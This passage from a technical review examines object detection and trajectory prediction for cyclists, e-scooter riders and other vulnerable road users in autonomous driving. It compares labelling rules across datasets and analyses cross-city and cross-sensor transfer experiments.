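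The effect on accuracy may be smaller in practice. In the same paper, a detector trained on ONCE scored only about two points lower on KITTI's two-wheelers than one trained on KITTI. Either the detector had enough margin to tolerate the difference in labelling rules, or the rules differ less than the averages suggest.

Other datasets separate riders from their vehicles in other ways. *D²-City* contains dashcam videos from Chinese cities, *InfraParis* was made for labelling every pixel of an image, and the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* covers winter driving. *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026) comes from Gothenburg, Sweden.

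| Source | Person riding a bicycle | Parked bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| *D²-City* (2019) | One box for the bicycle and one for each person, linked by a group number | Bicycle |
| *InfraParis* (2023) | Rider | Motorcycle and bicycle |
| *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) | Bicycle, marked "with rider" | Bicycle, marked "without rider" |
| Rasch and Pai | Cyclist, in one box with the bicycle | Bicycle |

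D²-City uses three boxes to label a father cycling with a child on the back seat, while MicroVision uses one. The number of "persons" in D²-City and the number of "pedestrians" in MicroVision therefore count different groups. Researchers can merge D²-City's boxes by their group number to get whole riders. Splitting MicroVision's boxes is harder, because a single box around a cyclist doesn't record where the person ends and the bicycle begins.

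Labels can also hide differences that matter for prediction. In InfraParis a rider is anyone who uses a device to travel, so cyclists and e-scooter riders share a label. A detector trained on those labels can't learn to tell the two groups apart, and researchers can't use the dataset to measure how well a detector finds each one.

Rasch and Pai's rule depends on whether the person is travelling on the vehicle. Someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian next to a bicycle, and becomes a cyclist once they get on. A cyclist waiting at a red light still counts as a cyclist. This suits a self-driving car, which has to predict that a waiting cyclist will soon ride off and a parked bicycle won't.

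### Datasets recorded in mixed traffic

Several research groups have recorded the kind of traffic that the older datasets lack. Working with a research centre in Bengaluru, Darshan, Rajesh and Kumari labelled lidar scans from busy junctions, main roads and mixed-use streets in Indian cities (*Eyes All Around*, 2026). The India Driving Dataset is an earlier collection of camera images, and *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of it that has pixel labels. View-of-Delft, recorded in the Netherlands, includes radar as well as lidar and camera data (*Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection*, 2024).

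For *Mixed Signals*, Luo, Dao and colleagues repeatedly drove three lidar-equipped vehicles through a Sydney junction that had two lidars on a pole. EuroCity Persons has the widest geographical range of these datasets. Braun (2022), in *Visual Detection and Pose Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users for Automated Driving*, describes it as nearly ten times the size of earlier datasets for detecting people in traffic.

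| Dataset | Place | Size and content | Classes | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru lidar set | Indian city streets | 5,200 scans, about 72,000 boxes | Car, truck, bus, motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian | Vehicle, all directions |
| India Driving Dataset (pixel-labelled part) | India | 10,003 images | 30, including background such as road and sky | Car |
| View-of-Delft | Delft | Lidar, camera and radar recordings of inner-city traffic at up to 30 km/h | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists and others | Car |
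| Mixed Signals | One junction in Sydney | 45,100 lidar scans, 240,600 boxes | Ten, including bicycle, motorcycle and portable personal mobility | Three vehicles and a roadside pole |
| MicroVision | Gothenburg | 8,706 images, 34,866 boxes | Pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooter rider, parked bicycle, parked e-scooter | Bicycle, e-scooter or person on foot |
| EuroCity Persons | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Over 47,300 images, 238,200 people | Pedestrians, cyclists and other riders | Car |

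Half of the boxes that Darshan and colleagues labelled in the Bengaluru set are cars, and more than a quarter are two-wheelers, with about 15,000 motorcyclists but only 4,800 cyclists. Cyclists appear at a rate of 0.9 per scan, which is three times the rate in nuScenes but only a seventh of the rate in ONCE. The proportions of road users in dense mixed traffic can therefore differ widely, and a detector trained to handle Indian motorcycles may still have had few bicycles in its training data.

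*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* uses data recorded from a bicycle. Even so, cyclists were the rarest of its three classes, with 2,496 boxes, compared with 10,996 for vehicles and 4,707 for pedestrians. The average of 2.4 cyclists per frame is well above that of nuScenes but below that of ONCE.

Some of these datasets also contain a higher share of vulnerable road users than the streets where they were recorded. In Mixed Signals they account for 50.3% of the boxes, but Luo and colleagues picked its 37 half-minute scenes for variety from two hours of rush-hour recording. Rasch and Pai chose frames for MicroVision partly to balance the classes, which helps explain why it has more e-scooter riders (5,091) than cyclists (4,772). Balancing gives a detector enough training examples of each class. However, a detector trained on MicroVision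 may overestimate the probability of e-scooters on an ordinary street, and its scores then need the same correction as those of a detector trained on too few e-scooters.

Most of the data also come from daylight and good weather, although EuroCity Persons includes night scenes. View-of-Delft was recorded at midday in clear conditions, and the Bengaluru scans were made during the day in mostly fair weather. Rasch and Pai filmed MicroVision throughout a year, but most of its images show daytime. Even datasets made for dense traffic therefore provide poor coverage of dark, wet streets full of bicycles without lights.

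### E-scooter riders

An e-scooter rider looks like a pedestrian from a distance but can travel as fast as a cyclist. A detector that picks the wrong class can therefore mislead the prediction module even when its box is perfect. Rasch and Pai trained three detectors to make this distinction. The best was RF-DETR, which belongs to the DETR family described in the theory section. These are its AP scores on scenes that it had not seen in training, along with the number of boxes for each class in the whole dataset:

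| Class | Boxes | Small | Medium | Large | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-scooter rider | 5,091 | 49.9 | 81.6 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| Cyclist | 4,772 | 33.2 | 72.5 | 93.2 | 81.3 |
| Parked e-scooter | 3,682 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 70.2 |
| Pedestrian | 17,032 | 43.8 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 62.9 |
| Parked bicycle | 4,289 | 23.3 | 41.1 | 81.8 | 59.7 |

E-scooter riders had the highest score, ahead of cyclists and well ahead of pedestrians, even though pedestrians had more than three times as many bounding boxes. The two other detectors, YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN, also scored highest on e-scooter riders. This is good evidence that e-scooter riders are not inherently difficult for a camera-based detector. With about 5,000 examples and their own class, they are easier to detect than most road users on the same streets. The poor results that theory predicts for them come from datasets that have too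 few examples or no separate class for them.

Distance makes a large difference to how well detectors do. "Small" here means a box with an area below 96 × 96 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. If the camera's view is about 90 degrees wide, a rider seen from behind, 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres across, counts as small beyond roughly 10 metres. A car at 30 km/h covers 10 metres in 1.2 seconds, so many of the riders it needs to detect early are small.

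A score of 49.9 doesn't mean that the detector misses half of them, because Rasch and Pai average AP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the upper end is very strict for small boxes. If a rider's box is 50 pixels wide, a sideways error of two pixels lowers the IoU to 0.92, so the detection counts as wrong at the 0.95 threshold. Such an error would hardly affect planning. Recall at a fixed confidence threshold would be more informative for safety.

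The training and test scenes also both come from Gothenburg, so the scores don't show how the detector would do in London or Delft. The camera was 1.0 to 1.5 metres above the ground on a handlebar, or in the hand of someone walking, and much of the footage shows pavements and cycle paths instead of the view from a traffic lane. Rasch and Pai used detectors to draft the labels and look for errors in them, including in the test set. People checked the detectors' output, but test labels made this way may agree with a detector more often than labels drawn from scratch would.

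Three annotators independently labelled 258 images. Their agreement on the class, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.94 for e-scooter riders, 0.92 for cyclists and 0.73 for parked e-scooters. Some of the detectors' apparent errors on parked vehicles may therefore be cases where people would also disagree. All three detectors struggled with parked bicycles and e-scooters, which often stand in dense clusters and hide one another.

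Anyone can repeat these tests because the *MicroVision dataset* record includes the images and the three trained detectors. Rasch and Pai describe two earlier e-scooter datasets, both American. One, from 2021, had about 10,000 images but only 83 scenes, and its benchmark model distinguished e-scooter riders from pedestrians. The other, from Charlottesville, Virginia, had about 2,000 images and 11,000 labelled objects. Most earlier e-scooter studies classified pictures already known to contain a rider, which is easier than finding the rider in a street scene. Most of the public data also came from North America.

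### Motorcyclists and cyclists in lidar scans

Lidar results from dense traffic are less encouraging for two-wheelers. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on 70% of the Bengaluru set and tested it on the rest, keeping each continuous recording entirely on one side of the split. These are the results for 3D boxes:

| Class | Boxes in the dataset | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 36,000 | 90.5 |
| Bus | 3,000 | 76.3 |
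| Truck | 5,200 | 74.2 |
| Cyclist | 4,800 | 69.5 |
| Motorcyclist | 15,000 | 68.1 |
| Pedestrian | 8,000 | 61.0 |

Frequency explains little of this order. Buses were the rarest class and came second, while motorcyclists were five times as common and came fifth. Object size explains more, partly because of the scoring rule. Darshan and colleagues required an IoU of 0.7 for every class, instead of the usual 0.5 for cyclists and pedestrians. At 0.7, a sideways error of 11 cm is enough to make the box for a 60 cm wide bicycle fail. Some of the gap between cars and cyclists would probably disappear under the usual rule.

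Darshan and colleagues still report familiar problems with detecting road users who are heavily hidden or so distant that they return few laser points, and with telling cyclists from motorcyclists. Confusing the two classes matters less if the car treats both with caution, but a motorcycle can accelerate much faster, so the wrong class can still lead to a wrong prediction of the rider's movement.

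None of the six classes in the Bengaluru set covers auto-rickshaws, the three-wheeled taxis common in Indian cities. They were part of the recorded traffic, but the scores don't measure how well the detector handles them. Darshan and colleagues can't release the data because of agreements with their industrial partner, and they didn't run other detectors on it for comparison, so it is hard to judge whether the score of 68.1 for motorcyclists reflects a difficult street or a weak detector.

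More examples do seem to help with bicycles. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained and tested a lidar detector, CenterPoint, on each of their datasets separately. On two-wheelers, a class combining bicycles and motorcycles, it scored 74.8 on ONCE, which has 6.3 cyclists per scan, and 42.4 on KITTI, which has 0.2.

But AP rises with the number of cyclists even when the detector is no better at finding them. Suppose a detector finds 75% of cyclists and produces one false alarm in every ten scans. With 0.3 cyclists per scan, it finds an average of 0.225 per scan with 0.1 false alarms, a precision of 69%. With 6.3 cyclists per scan, the same detector finds 4.7, still with 0.1 false alarms, and its precision is 98%. This effect could explain part of the difference between ONCE and KITTI, though their sensors also differ. Comparing recall at a fixed number of false alarms per scan would be fairer.

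### Partly hidden riders

None of these benchmarks gives a cyclist's detection score at different levels of occlusion. The closest evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, whose vehicles and roadside lidars could share what they received. They tested detectors with and without this sharing at the Sydney junction. The class "Bike" combines bicycles, motorbikes and portable personal mobility devices. These are AP scores at an IoU of 0.5:

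| Class | One vehicle alone | Best result with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 42 | 84 |
| Bike | 19 | 79 |
| Pedestrian | 41 | 70 |

Sharing doubled the score for vehicles and quadrupled it for two-wheelers. The benchmark counts a rider as present if enough laser points hit them from any of the sensors at the junction, so a vehicle alone is marked down for riders it can't see. That is a flaw for judging the detector, but it helps in estimating how much one viewpoint misses. In a second test, a small electric vehicle alone scored 28 on two-wheelers and the roadside unit alone scored 20. One method of combining the two scored 60.

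Part of the gain must come from riders whom the vehicle can already see, because the extra sensors add laser points on them too. The test data are only four half-minute scenes, all from the same junction as the training data. The scores are also almost the same at an IoU threshold of 0.7 as at 0.5, which is strange for objects as narrow as bicycles. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, though some improvement is plausible.

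Camera detectors have a related problem with overlapping people. Braun analysed the errors of the best of four detectors on EuroCity Persons and traced its weaknesses in dense traffic to non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes. This step had to give up either recall or precision, the same conflict that the theory section worked out for two cyclists in line. Braun then trained a neural network to delete the boxes, using the position of each pedestrian's head as an extra clue, but it did no better. When two people overlapped heavily, the network often could not determine whose head it had detected.

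MicroVision offers similar evidence. RF-DETR handled partly visible road users better than YOLO11, which relies on non-maximum suppression and sometimes drew an extra cyclist box around a person pushing a bicycle. Rasch and Pai suggest that non-maximum suppression may be the cause. Their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because RF-DETR also has more than twice as many parameters. YOLO11 was slightly better on small cyclists and clearly better on small e-scooter riders.

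### The long tail and the missing cargo bike

Benchmarks seldom score detectors on rarer types of road user. nuScenes has a "personal mobility" class for people on scooters, skateboards and Segways, but its standard ten-class benchmark excludes it. Argoverse 2, a lidar dataset from six American cities, has a similar class called "wheeled rider". Some newer benchmarks for long-tailed detection do score such classes, but a score for "wheeled rider" still combines e-scooters with skateboards.

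To find out how rare these types are, Embacher and colleagues had annotators inspect 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the India Driving Dataset. The annotators looked for 90 rare kinds of object and scene, among them city scooters, Segways, three-wheelers, wheelchairs and bicycle trailers. Each of the 30 rarest kinds appeared in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some in fewer than 50. Only one of the 11 datasets, a collection made for traffic signs, contained all 90.

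These are counts of images, and several images may show the same wheelchair, so they can't be used directly in the Good–Turing estimate. They still give a sense of how little a detector can learn about such road users from ordinary recordings. The *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* has a class for horse-drawn buggies with only one example in the training data.

A developer with a large archive could search it for more examples. Embacher and colleagues tested how well existing image-and-language models do this from a written description, without further training. If an archive held 100 images of a rare type, the best model's first 100 results would contain about 18 of them, on average across the 90 types. Small objects were much harder to find. One model's average search score was 13.5 out of 100 for the largest third of objects and 1.5 for the smallest third. Further training helped,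 but Embacher and colleagues still call the results unsatisfactory.

Cargo bikes are missing from their list of 90. No public driving dataset with a separate cargo-bike class turned up elsewhere either, although a small one may exist. Existing rules scatter these bikes across other classes or leave them out:

- Rasch and Pai count tricycles with two front wheels as bicycles, which takes in many family cargo bikes. They excluded large delivery bikes as too rare.
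- *BadODD* (2024), a camera dataset from Bangladesh, defines classes by the number of wheels and the source of power. A cargo bike with two wheels is a bicycle there. One with three falls into a class for small pedal-driven three-wheelers.
- Embacher and colleagues have a "three wheeler" class and a "bicycle trailer" class, but nothing for a two-wheeled bike with a box in front.

Leaving a rare type of road user unlabelled can be worse than having no pictures of it. Ordinary detector training treats everything without a bounding box as background. If a delivery bike appears unlabelled in a training image, training penalises the detector for finding it, so the detector learns to ignore delivery bikes.

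Without a separate class, cargo bikes also have no published detection scores comparable to those for e-scooter riders. Where they count as bicycles, a detector could miss all of them with little effect on its bicycle score. If one labelled bicycle in 50 is a cargo bike, missing them all lowers bicycle recall by at most two percentage points. Engineers could find such a failure with a small test. With 100 different cargo bikes, each labelled once, they could measure a recall of 90% to within about six percentage points.

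## Transfer experiments: training in one city and testing in another

Theory allows a detector to do worse on crowded streets, and the dataset counts give reasons to expect it. A transfer experiment measures whether it happens. Researchers train a detector on dataset A and test it zero-shot on dataset B, which means without any training on B. They then compare its score with that of an in-domain detector, one of the same design trained on B:

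transfer gap = AP(trained on B, tested on B) − AP(trained on A, tested on B)

The transfer gap is the difference between the scores of a detector trained elsewhere and one trained on local data. Both are tested on the same scenes, so a difficult dataset lowers both scores. Comparing a detector's score in a new city with its own score at home can be very misleading. In one experiment in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a lidar detector trained on nuScenes scored 38.1 on nearby cars in nuScenes and 38.2 on those in a dataset that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, California. A detector trained on Lyft's data scored 87.3 on the same Palo Alto scenes, so the transfer gap was 49 points even though the nuScenes detector scored about the same on both datasets.

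The in-domain score depends on the target dataset's training data. If that data contains few cyclists, a detector trained on it will be poor at finding them, so a small gap between its score and the transferred detector's score is little evidence that the transferred detector finds cyclists well. The gap also reflects all the differences between the two datasets, including streets, road users, sensors and the rules for drawing boxes.

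### German and American cars

Wang and colleagues trained two lidar detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on all five. KITTI is from Germany, and the other four are wholly or partly American. The tests covered only cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. On unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on KITTI scored 11.9 on Waymo's data, compared with 85.3 for one trained on Waymo. A detector trained on Waymo scored 13.1 on KITTI, compared with 82.5 for one trained on KITTI.

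Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU threshold on KITTI to find out whether the detectors were missing cars or only misplacing the boxes. Below about 0.4, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. These detectors had found the cars but drawn poor boxes, mostly because they predicted the wrong car size. Lidar hits only the sides of a car that face it, so a detector has to infer the rest from its training data.

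The average car is 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres in KITTI, and the average vehicle in Waymo's data is 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres. A box of the German size, centred perfectly on a vehicle of the American size, has an IoU of only 0.57 and counts as a miss. Wang and colleagues tried several corrections:

| Correction | Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 13.1 |
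| Give each detected car its true size | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Add the average size difference to each predicted box | 16.2 | 3.9 |
| Resize the cars in the training scans, then train further | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| Train further on ten labelled scenes from the target | 70.9 | 67.0 |
| In-domain detector | 85.3 | 82.5 |

The first correction uses the true car sizes from the test data, so it is useful only for diagnosing the problem. It closes most of the accuracy gap, which is strong evidence that car size was the main cause. Adding a fixed amount to each box works badly because the detector already adjusts its boxes partway towards the sizes of the cars it detects. Resizing the cars in the training data requires only the average car dimensions in the target city, which a developer could get from sales figures.

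A wrong box size is less dangerous than a missed car, but it still matters in a narrow street. A box half a metre too narrow leaves out 25 cm of the car on each side, which could be most of the gap between two passing cars.

These results don't apply directly to cyclists. Bicycles probably vary less in size between countries than cars do, so a low score for cyclists could mean that the detector is actually missing them. However, labelling rules that leave out the rider can change the box in a similar way to differences in car size.

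### Two-wheelers in Chinese cities

Soum-Fontez and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with two-wheelers and pedestrians included. They used KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo's data and ONCE, the Chinese dataset with by far the most cyclists per scan. Every model saw about a million scans during training, so differences in training length don't explain the results. These are the AP scores for CenterPoint, the better of their two detectors on ONCE, with in-domain scores marked by an asterisk:

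| Trained on | ONCE: cars | ONCE: two-wheelers | ONCE: pedestrians | KITTI: cars | KITTI: two-wheelers | KITTI: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 83.0* | 74.8* | 34.1* | 55.5 | 40.1 | 33.5 |
| KITTI | 23.2 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 68.2* | 42.4* | 31.5* |
| nuScenes | 18.0 | 2.7 | 10.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Waymo | 46.3 | 23.9 | 43.6 | 11.6 | 43.6 | 47.4 |
| The other three together | 49.0 | 26.8 | 40.0 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 48.0 |

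On ONCE, the detector trained on Waymo's data kept 56% of the in-domain score for cars but only 32% for two-wheelers. The detectors trained on KITTI and nuScenes found almost no two-wheelers at all.

The same Waymo-trained detector did slightly better on KITTI's two-wheelers than the detector trained on KITTI, with an AP of 43.6 against 42.4. It could evidently recognise cyclists in another country and through another lidar, at least where they were rare. On ONCE, which has about 30 times as many cyclists per scan, its AP fell to 23.9. It fell despite AP's tendency, shown in the previous section, to rise with the number of cyclists even when the detector is no better at finding them. Such a fall would be expected if crowding makes riders harder to detect.

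The main alternative explanation is that the datasets label cyclists differently. Waymo's boxes are taller than ONCE's, which cover only the bicycle. At each dataset's average box size, a perfectly placed Waymo box has an IoU of 0.65 with an ONCE box. A sideways error of 12 cm is enough to bring that below the 0.5 threshold, whereas a box of the right size could be 27 cm off before falling below it.

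However, the labelling mismatch between ONCE and KITTI was even larger, and the ONCE-trained detector still came within about two points of the KITTI-trained detector's score on KITTI. Labelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 51 points that the Waymo-trained detector lost on ONCE. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the KITTI-trained detector had few cyclists to learn from, and comparison with a stronger baseline might have shown a larger loss.

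Pedestrian detection is the clearest case in which training on another city's data worked better than training on local data. The Waymo-trained detector beat the in-domain detector by 9.5 points on ONCE and 15.9 on KITTI. Waymo's data has several times as many pedestrians per scan as either dataset, so the detector had many more examples to learn from. A company with a large foreign dataset might therefore detect pedestrians in a new city better than one that trains on a small local dataset.

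The very low scores for two-wheelers are weaker evidence about Chinese traffic than they appear, because the detector trained on nuScenes also scored 1.7 on two-wheelers and 7.8 on cars in quiet German streets. The lidar used to collect nuScenes returned far fewer points per road user than those used for the other datasets, so the sensor is a likely cause. KITTI has labels only for what is in front of the car, so a detector trained on it is poorly prepared for scans covering all directions.

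The gap also depends on the detector. Over all classes on ONCE, training on Waymo's data instead of ONCE's lowered CenterPoint's mAP by 31 points and PointRCNN's by only 20. PointRCNN's score had less room to fall, since it was 36.3 in-domain, compared with 60.2 for CenterPoint.

### Training on several datasets at once

If each dataset lacks something, a natural response is to combine them. Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained on three datasets at a time and tested on the fourth. Their method, MDT3D, works like this:

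1. It translates the labels of every dataset into five shared classes: small, medium and large vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians.
2. It draws equal numbers of scans from each dataset, so that Waymo's much larger collection doesn't dominate.
3. It cuts labelled road users out of some scans and pastes their laser points into others, including scans from other datasets. Soum-Fontez and colleagues call this object injection. The aim is to bring each class up to the highest average count per scan among the three training datasets.

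The mAP scores for CenterPoint were mixed:

| Tested on | Best single source | Three sources together | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 43.0 (ONCE) | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 28.8 (Waymo) | 38.2 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 7.2 (Waymo) | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 13.0 (ONCE) | 6.4 | 40.2 |

Joint training beat the best single source on two targets and lost on the other two, scoring half as much as the best single source on Waymo's data. The argument for joint training is that a developer doesn't know in advance which single source will work. For example, a model trained on nuScenes alone scored only 12.6 on German streets.

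The 38.2 mAP on ONCE is doubtful because the five class scores in the same paper average 32.3. If 32.3 is correct, the gain over Waymo alone is 3.5 points instead of 9.4. Soum-Fontez and colleagues also credit object injection with raising mAP from 28.6 to 38.2, but the rise would then be only to 32.3.

Two-wheelers gained even less, from 23.9 to 26.8, and the injection rule may explain this. When ONCE is the target, the other datasets average at most about 0.3 cyclists per scan, so the method has almost no cyclists to add. Including motorcycles would change this figure somewhat. The detector still trains on sparse traffic and is then tested on scans averaging 6.3 cyclists. Pasting in 20 times as many cyclists would have tested more directly whether crowded training scenes help, although pasted riders don't block one another from view as real ones do.

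Longer training helped the model trained on a mixture of datasets more than the one trained on Waymo's data alone. Without object injection, the mixed-data model's score on ONCE rose from 23.4 mAP after half a million scans to 32.0 after 3.5 million. The Waymo-only model started higher, at 26.0, but levelled off at 29.8.

### Changing only the sensors

None of these experiments can separate the effect of traffic from that of the sensors. For *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) therefore built CamShift, a simulated dataset in which the camera positions change but the streets, traffic, weather, lenses and labelling rules stay the same. Two sets of cameras recorded every scene simultaneously, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a small car. The small-car cameras were 50 cm lower and somewhat closer together.

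A detector that relies on camera height will misjudge distance after such a change. On a flat road, the point where an object touches the ground appears below the horizon by

offset in pixels = focal length × camera height / distance

If the camera was mounted 1.6 metres above the road in training but 1.1 metres above it in testing, a cyclist 10 metres away appears at the same position in the image as a cyclist 14.5 metres away did in training. A detector that estimated distance only from that position would place the cyclist 4.5 metres too far away.

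Embacher and colleagues tested six camera detectors on the small-car images, with these mAP scores:

| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 |

Across swaps in both directions, the average loss was 19.6 points, and individual losses ranged from about 4 to 39. Changing the camera position can therefore produce a gap as large as many between real cities. Even the boxes that still counted as correct were on average 34 cm further off on the small-car images.

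Embacher and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' design. The two BEVFormer models divide the ground around the car into a fixed grid and use the known camera positions to calculate which part of the image belongs to each cell. PETR and StreamPETR learn more of this geometry from the training images, so they depend more on the original cameras. Embacher and colleagues also used a neural rendering model to redraw the SUV images from the small car's lower viewpoint. Training on those images recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points lost on average on the small car.

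CamShift is a simulation, and only 9% of its labelled road users are bicycles or motorcycles. Its scores are averaged over seven classes, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for cyclists than for cars. In a side result relevant to dense streets, the detectors scored 3.4 points lower on the small car even with in-domain training, probably because nearby vehicles block more of a low camera's view.

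Real cameras also differ in their lenses. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View*, trained a multi-camera detector on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo's data. It scored 4.0 mAP, compared with 55.2 for a detector trained on Waymo's data. In the opposite direction, a detector trained on Waymo's data scored 3.2 on nuScenes, compared with 47.5 for one trained on nuScenes. These scores cover only vehicles, which are common in both datasets, so a shortage of training examples is unlikely to explain the drop.

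Most of the trouble was in judging distance. The height of an object in the image is

height in pixels = focal length × real height / distance

If the new camera has twice the focal length, a car 20 metres away fills as many pixels as one at 10 metres did in training. A detector that has learned to infer distance from size will place it at 10 metres. nuScenes scoring accepts a box only if its centre is within a few metres of the right place, so this error alone can make an otherwise good detection count as a miss. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues used one formula to correct the distance estimate for focal length, the score on Waymo's data rose from 4.0 to 27.2, recovering 23 of the 51 lost points without any training images from Waymo.

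Lidar has a similar problem because vehicles with different lidar layouts produce different point clouds even within one region, as *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out. Newer benchmarks that compare whole datasets still don't separate the causes of poor transfer. *MAGneT-3D* (2026), for example, tests camera detectors across nuScenes, Waymo, Lyft and ONCE, which also differ in their class lists and in where objects typically appear around the car. A low score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a detector doesn't transfer, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that crowded traffic is the reason.

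### Keeping the sensors and changing the city

nuScenes allows a cleaner test, because its cars carried the same sensors in Boston and Singapore and its labels follow one set of rules. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained StreamPETR on the Singapore scenes alone and tested it in Boston. It scored 10.2 mAP. For scale, the detector that Wang, Zhao and colleagues used scored 32.8 on nuScenes when it trained and was tested on both cities. That was a different detector on different test scenes, so the comparison is rough.

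The comparison planned by Qian and colleagues also has a flaw. Their upper reference is a detector trained on all 28,130 training samples in nuScenes, while the Singapore part has 12,435. The reference detector's training data therefore includes Boston and is also more than twice as large. A detector trained on about 12,000 samples from Boston would be a fairer reference.

Qian and colleagues also tested how much the city's appearance matters. They generated synthetic training images that kept the Singapore road layouts and objects but imitated Boston's buildings, light and vegetation. These images raised the score to 13.1, while images generated with Singapore descriptions raised it to 11.2, so matching Boston's appearance added about two points. Either appearance explains little of the loss, or the synthetic images didn't imitate Boston well enough.

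The same split can test a car's planned path. Qian and colleagues trained UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, on the Singapore data and the synthetic images, then tested it in Boston. Its planned path was on average 0.98 metres from the human driver's path when the synthetic images imitated Boston, and 1.17 metres when they came from Singapore descriptions.

The model wasn't driving, however. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in its planning tests on nuScenes. The planner doesn't control the recorded car, so a small early error can't grow or be corrected.

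Traffic rules can also change between cities. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) notes that traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, and that Singapore has more curved junctions. For the planner this is partly concept shift, because a plan that is correct in Boston can put the car on the wrong side of the road in Singapore.

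The drop in performance was milder in *nuCarla* (2025), a simulation with fixed sensors. Camera detectors did worse on two maps not used in training, one of them a dense city, but still worked reasonably well. The same simulator rendered every map, so the new streets probably differed less from the training streets than Singapore does from Boston.

These tests suggest that perception can get worse in a new city even when the sensors stay the same. They don't isolate the effect of dense bicycle traffic, because nuScenes averages only 0.3 cyclists per scan. To isolate it, researchers would need to drive the same car through quiet and crowded streets, label both sets of data by the same rules and report results for cyclists separately.

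### Predicting and planning among scooters

The HetroD recordings from Taiwan allow something close to a transfer test for the later stages of a driving system. Chen and colleagues used them to test two leading prediction models, MTR and Wayformer. The models received road users' recorded paths instead of raw images, so a car's missed detections could not affect the results.

Each model forecasts several possible paths for a road user and gives each a probability. The score, called Brier-FDE, takes the forecast that ends nearest to the road user's real position and combines two errors:

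Brier-FDE = distance between the two end points in metres + (1 − *p*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to that forecast. The second term is at most 1, so a score of 7 means that even the best forecast ended at least 6 metres from the right place. Lower is better. These are the errors on HetroD:

| Trained on | Recorded from | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Car | 6.76 | 9.37 |
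| Waymo | Car | 6.71 | 10.75 |
| SinD, Chinese junctions with traffic lights | Drone | 3.30 | 9.23 |
| HetroD, different sites | Drone | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| HetroD, same sites | Drone | 0.44 | 0.75 |

When tested on HetroD, MTR trained on Waymo's data has about six times the error of MTR trained on HetroD data from sites outside the test set. The error is 15 times as large when the comparison model's training data includes the test sites.

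Crowded traffic doesn't explain all of that either, because a model trained in Taiwan also did badly on American roads. MTR had an error of 26.5 on Waymo's data when trained on HetroD, compared with 2.3 when trained on Waymo's own data. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to viewpoint. A drone keeps every road user in view all the time, while a car's sensors lose track of those hidden behind other vehicles and record broken tracks. Models trained on one kind of track do badly on the other.

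The comparisons within HetroD avoid this problem because the drones and the labelling method stayed the same. Moving to different sites raised the error by 166% for MTR and 104% for Wayformer. Training on the morning rush and testing in the quieter late morning lowered MTR's error by only 5% and raised Wayformer's by only 1%. New street layouts mattered far more than a drop in traffic. Chen and colleagues didn't test the more worrying shift, from quiet hours to busy ones.

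They did break down MTR's errors on HetroD by type of road user and by how crowded and mixed each scene was:

| Test cases in HetroD | Trained on Waymo | Trained on SinD | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
| Two-wheelers | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Less crowded and mixed | 5.01 | 3.08 | 0.90 |
| More crowded and mixed | 8.04 | 4.25 | 1.06 |

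The last two rows are the best evidence in these experiments for an effect of dense mixed traffic. The viewpoint is the same in both, but in the more crowded scenes the error rises by 60% for the model trained on Waymo's data, 38% for the one trained on SinD and 18% for the one trained on HetroD. The error rose less for models trained on more mixed traffic. The HetroD model's training data also included the test sites, which may account for part of its advantage, but the SinD model's did not.

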